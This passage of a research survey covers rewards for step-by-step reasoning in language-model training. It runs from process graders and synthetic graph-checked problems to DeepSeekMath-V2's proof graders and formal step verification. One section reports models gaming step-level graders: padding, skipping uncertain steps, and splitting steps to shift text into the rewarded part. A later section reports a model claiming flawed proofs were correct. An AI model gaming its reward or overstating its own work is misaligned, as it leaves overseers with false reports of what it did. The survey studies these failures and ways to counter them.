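The paper's case for this is that failed solutions often begin with correct steps. In a sample of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. For 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, a model had failed in all 32 attempts, but continuing from the correct beginning of a failed attempt produced a right answer at least once.

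This second result is weaker than it looks. If a question has 32 failed attempts and the model continues the beginning of each one 32 times, the question could get about a thousand new tries. A model that solves a question 0.3% of the time would fail all 32 attempts 91% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 95% of the time, even if it started each one from scratch.

For example, a group might contain four responses, one right and three wrong, where each wrong response is correct for the first 34% of its length. The method subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

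1. The right response has a value of 1. Each wrong response averages 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 over its length.
2. The group's mean is (1 + 3 × 0.17) / 4 = 0.38.
3. Tokens in the right response get 1 − 0.38 = +0.62. Tokens in a correct beginning get 0.5 − 0.38 = +0.12, and all later tokens in the wrong responses get −0.38.

If all four responses are wrong, the mean is 0.17, so the correct beginnings get +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17. The model can therefore learn from groups that would provide no training signal under an outcome reward.

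The method raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO for the three Qwen3 models tested. On AIME 2024 and 2025, pass@128 rose from 53.3% to 59.9% for the 8-billion-parameter base model, and by 2.5 to 3.5 points for the other two. So the method helps models reach right answers, and more varied ones. But a false positive still earns the full reward, because the grader doesn't evaluate responses with right answers.

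### Models that learn to please the grader

DeepSeek's worry about exploitation was justified. When Ye and colleagues added the grader's average score to the reward, their models learned to raise that average by writing long, repetitive solutions full of safe steps. The variety of responses collapsed, and all three models were less accurate than those trained with plain GRPO. *Save the Good Prefix* reports a similar loss with this kind of reward on its own three models.

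Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before the first detected mistake. The model began to write only steps with very high confidence and skip uncertain ones, leaving the kind of gaps in the reasoning that the reward was supposed to prevent. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, a step was whatever followed the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, because this moved text out of the step with the mistake and into the rewarded part. The researchers stopped most of this by not rewarding the text just before the mistake, over a stretch equal in length to the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model labels its steps, which was another of DeepSeek's objections.

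The designs that worked leave a model less to gain from a high reasoning score. FAPO uses the score only to reduce the reward for a correct answer. PROF leaves the score out of the reward, although a high-scoring response is still more likely to pass the filter and be reinforced. A model could learn to exploit either design, but it would also have to get the answer right.

Grading the reasoning now takes less computation. FAPO lengthened training by less than 20%. The detector's share of the time fell from 18% to 10% when the model being trained wrote longer chains, of about 12,000 tokens, because the detector's own output barely grew. The small grader in *Save the Good Prefix* lengthened each training step by about 10%. PROF has to generate extra responses, but it still beat GRPO by almost 2 points when Ye and colleagues gave both the same amount of computation.

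Grading with little compute also relies on favorable conditions. FAPO's detector receives the correct answer along with the solution, which makes mistakes easier to find, and all these graders were trained on the kind of mathematics they later graded.

A more general concern is that rewarding chains of thought for how they look can make them less candid, and OpenAI (September 2026) keeps automated graders from seeing its models' chains.

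### Problems built so that every step can be checked

All the studies above estimate soundness with a fallible judge. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by generating their own problems. A program builds a graph of quantities that depend on each other, then turns it into a story. In an invented example, a zoo has 4 lions, twice as many bears as lions, and 3 more wolves than bears. The graph runs from lions to bears to wolves, with the values 4, 8 and 11.

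Another program converts the model's solution back into a graph and compares it with the original graph. It checks each quantity's value and which other quantities the model used to calculate it. If the solution gives 9 bears and then adds 3 to get 11 wolves, the final answer is right, but the program detects that the number of bears is wrong. A solution counts as correct only if every quantity and the final answer match.

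The researchers pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations and compared several rewards:

| Solution | Answer only | 20% answer, 80% steps | Answer, if every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lions, 8 bears, 11 wolves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 lions, 9 bears, 11 wolves | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
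| 4 lions, 8 bears, 12 wolves | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The scores are worked out here for the zoo example. On harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, checking the steps as well raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points. The mixture in the middle column and the strict reward in the last column both did well, and the models made fewer mistakes about which quantities depend on which.

The strict reward does well even though it gives no partial credit, so at least some of the gain seems to come from not rewarding false positives. This is hard to establish with ordinary text, where a better reward usually also brings in knowledge from a stronger model, as the rubrics of Mang and colleagues did. However, the measure of success was the same check that the reward used, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from more correct answers and how much from sounder reasoning.

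The exact check also makes the study useful for the dispute about coverage, because lucky answers can't inflate its pass@k. On problems in the pre-training range, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, training on problems at the edge of the base model's ability raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training on problems too easy or too hard for the model helped less.

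Zhang and colleagues also varied the prior directly by including a second kind of story in pre-training, but only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, GRPO failed to carry the model's skills over to the second kind of story. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Results on the hardest problems were also 10.8% better when part of the computation was used for mid-training (more next-token training on problems close to those used for reinforcement learning) than when all of it was used for GRPO.

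The models were tiny and were trained on only one type of word problem. Since the program compares each solution with one reference graph, a valid solution that takes another route might also fail. The method works only for problems written from their solutions, so it can't check a chain of thought for an AIME question.

### Grading whole proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to the subject with a grader that reads complete proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeekMath-V2* points out that rewarding final answers doesn't work when the task is to prove something. Grading the whole proof also avoids having to define a step.

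The grader's training data came from 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. An earlier model wrote solutions, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grader was then trained with reinforcement learning to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

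This reward has the same weakness as an outcome reward on a math question. The grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore used mathematicians' ratings of the first grader's reports to train a second grader, which checks whether each alleged error exists and whether the errors justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so that invented errors were no longer rewarded. The second grader's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. This rise is not independent evidence of better reports, because the first grader was trained to increase the same ratings.

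The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. When Shao and colleagues asked an earlier version to do this, it tended to claim that its proof was correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. They changed the reward to

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − actual score|) × rating of the self-assessment

If the second grader fully accepts the self-assessment, the formula gives these results:

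| Actual score of the proof | Score the model claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns some reward for admitting that its proof has failed, but much less than for fixing it, so its best strategy is to look for errors and repair them before submitting the proof.

As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. Human scoring was too slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it. The grader reads each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every report of an error. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score, and if no report is confirmed, it gets a 1. Doubtful cases are discarded or sent to a person. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring completely.

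Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if the grader misses a flaw every time, the proof is labeled 1, and the next grader learns that such proofs are correct. The risk is greater because the model that writes the proofs starts each round as a copy of the grader.

### Contest results and what they took

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's final proofs, so the main results don't depend on the model's own judgment. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and four of six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The Putnam problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen solutions to some of them, but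 this is less likely for the 2025 International Olympiad.

Shao and colleagues also report that the model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. They scored the proofs with their own grader, which they had also used to train the model, so the comparison favors the model.

The contest scores required an enormous search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, preferably ones describing errors, and wrote 512 improved versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also got 64 reports, a single unsolved problem would take more than 8,000 proofs and half a million reports, which few uses of a language model could justify.

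The search shows that the grader is useful. Every fully solved problem ended with a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when the model didn't solve a problem, it usually pointed out the real gaps in its proof. The paper doesn't report contest scores for a model trained without the second grader or the reward for honest self-assessment, so the results can't show how much these contributed.

### Proofs that a program can check

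Proofs written in formal languages such as Isabelle and Lean can be checked without a judge, and systems that write them have done about as well on contest problems as systems that rely on one. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025.

A formal prover can check a language model's reasoning without the model writing whole formal proofs. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, the model writes its reasoning in words and adds a short record for each step. The record gives the earlier statements the step depends on, the logical rule, and the conclusion in formal notation. A prover checks whether each conclusion follows. A right answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails.

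The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles with this reward and, separately, with a reward for answers and format. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the written reasoning was sound. On the hard puzzles, the results were:

| Reward | Right answers | Right answer and sound chain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and format | 91.31% | 21.97% |
| Complete proofs in Lean | 92.29% | 33.11% |
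| Step records checked by a prover | 92.97% | 76.07% |

No other comparison in this field shows such a large difference in soundness at the same accuracy. One reason may be that every answer was either true or false, which is easy to guess.

Asking for complete Lean proofs failed because a model of this size could rarely write them. Only 13.77% of its responses to the hard puzzles earned the full reward. The proofs that Lean accepted mostly consisted of one general-purpose command that had little to do with the model's reasoning in words, so they verified the answer but not that reasoning.

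Even with the step records, about 17% of all responses had a correct answer but a reasoning chain that the judge rejected. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, but the prover checks only the formal records, and the surrounding sentences can contain claims that no record covers.

Translation is the weak point of formal checking in general. Suppose the task is to prove that n² − 6n + 10 is positive for every positive whole number n. The usual proof rewrites the expression as (n − 3)² + 1. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so if someone translates the task using them, n² − 6n is never negative and the whole expression is at least 10. Lean will accept a one-line proof that it is positive. That proof is valid, but it is about a different expression, which equals 10 at n = 3 where the original equals 1.

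The logic puzzles avoided this danger because the dataset supplied the premises in formal notation. Most questions come only in words, so a person or a model has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the question. That is much less work than checking a long proof, but it still requires judgment.

Research mathematics now raises the same issue on a large scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. When there is a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Somebody has to read the argument in the other manuscripts, whose results OpenAI says could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).
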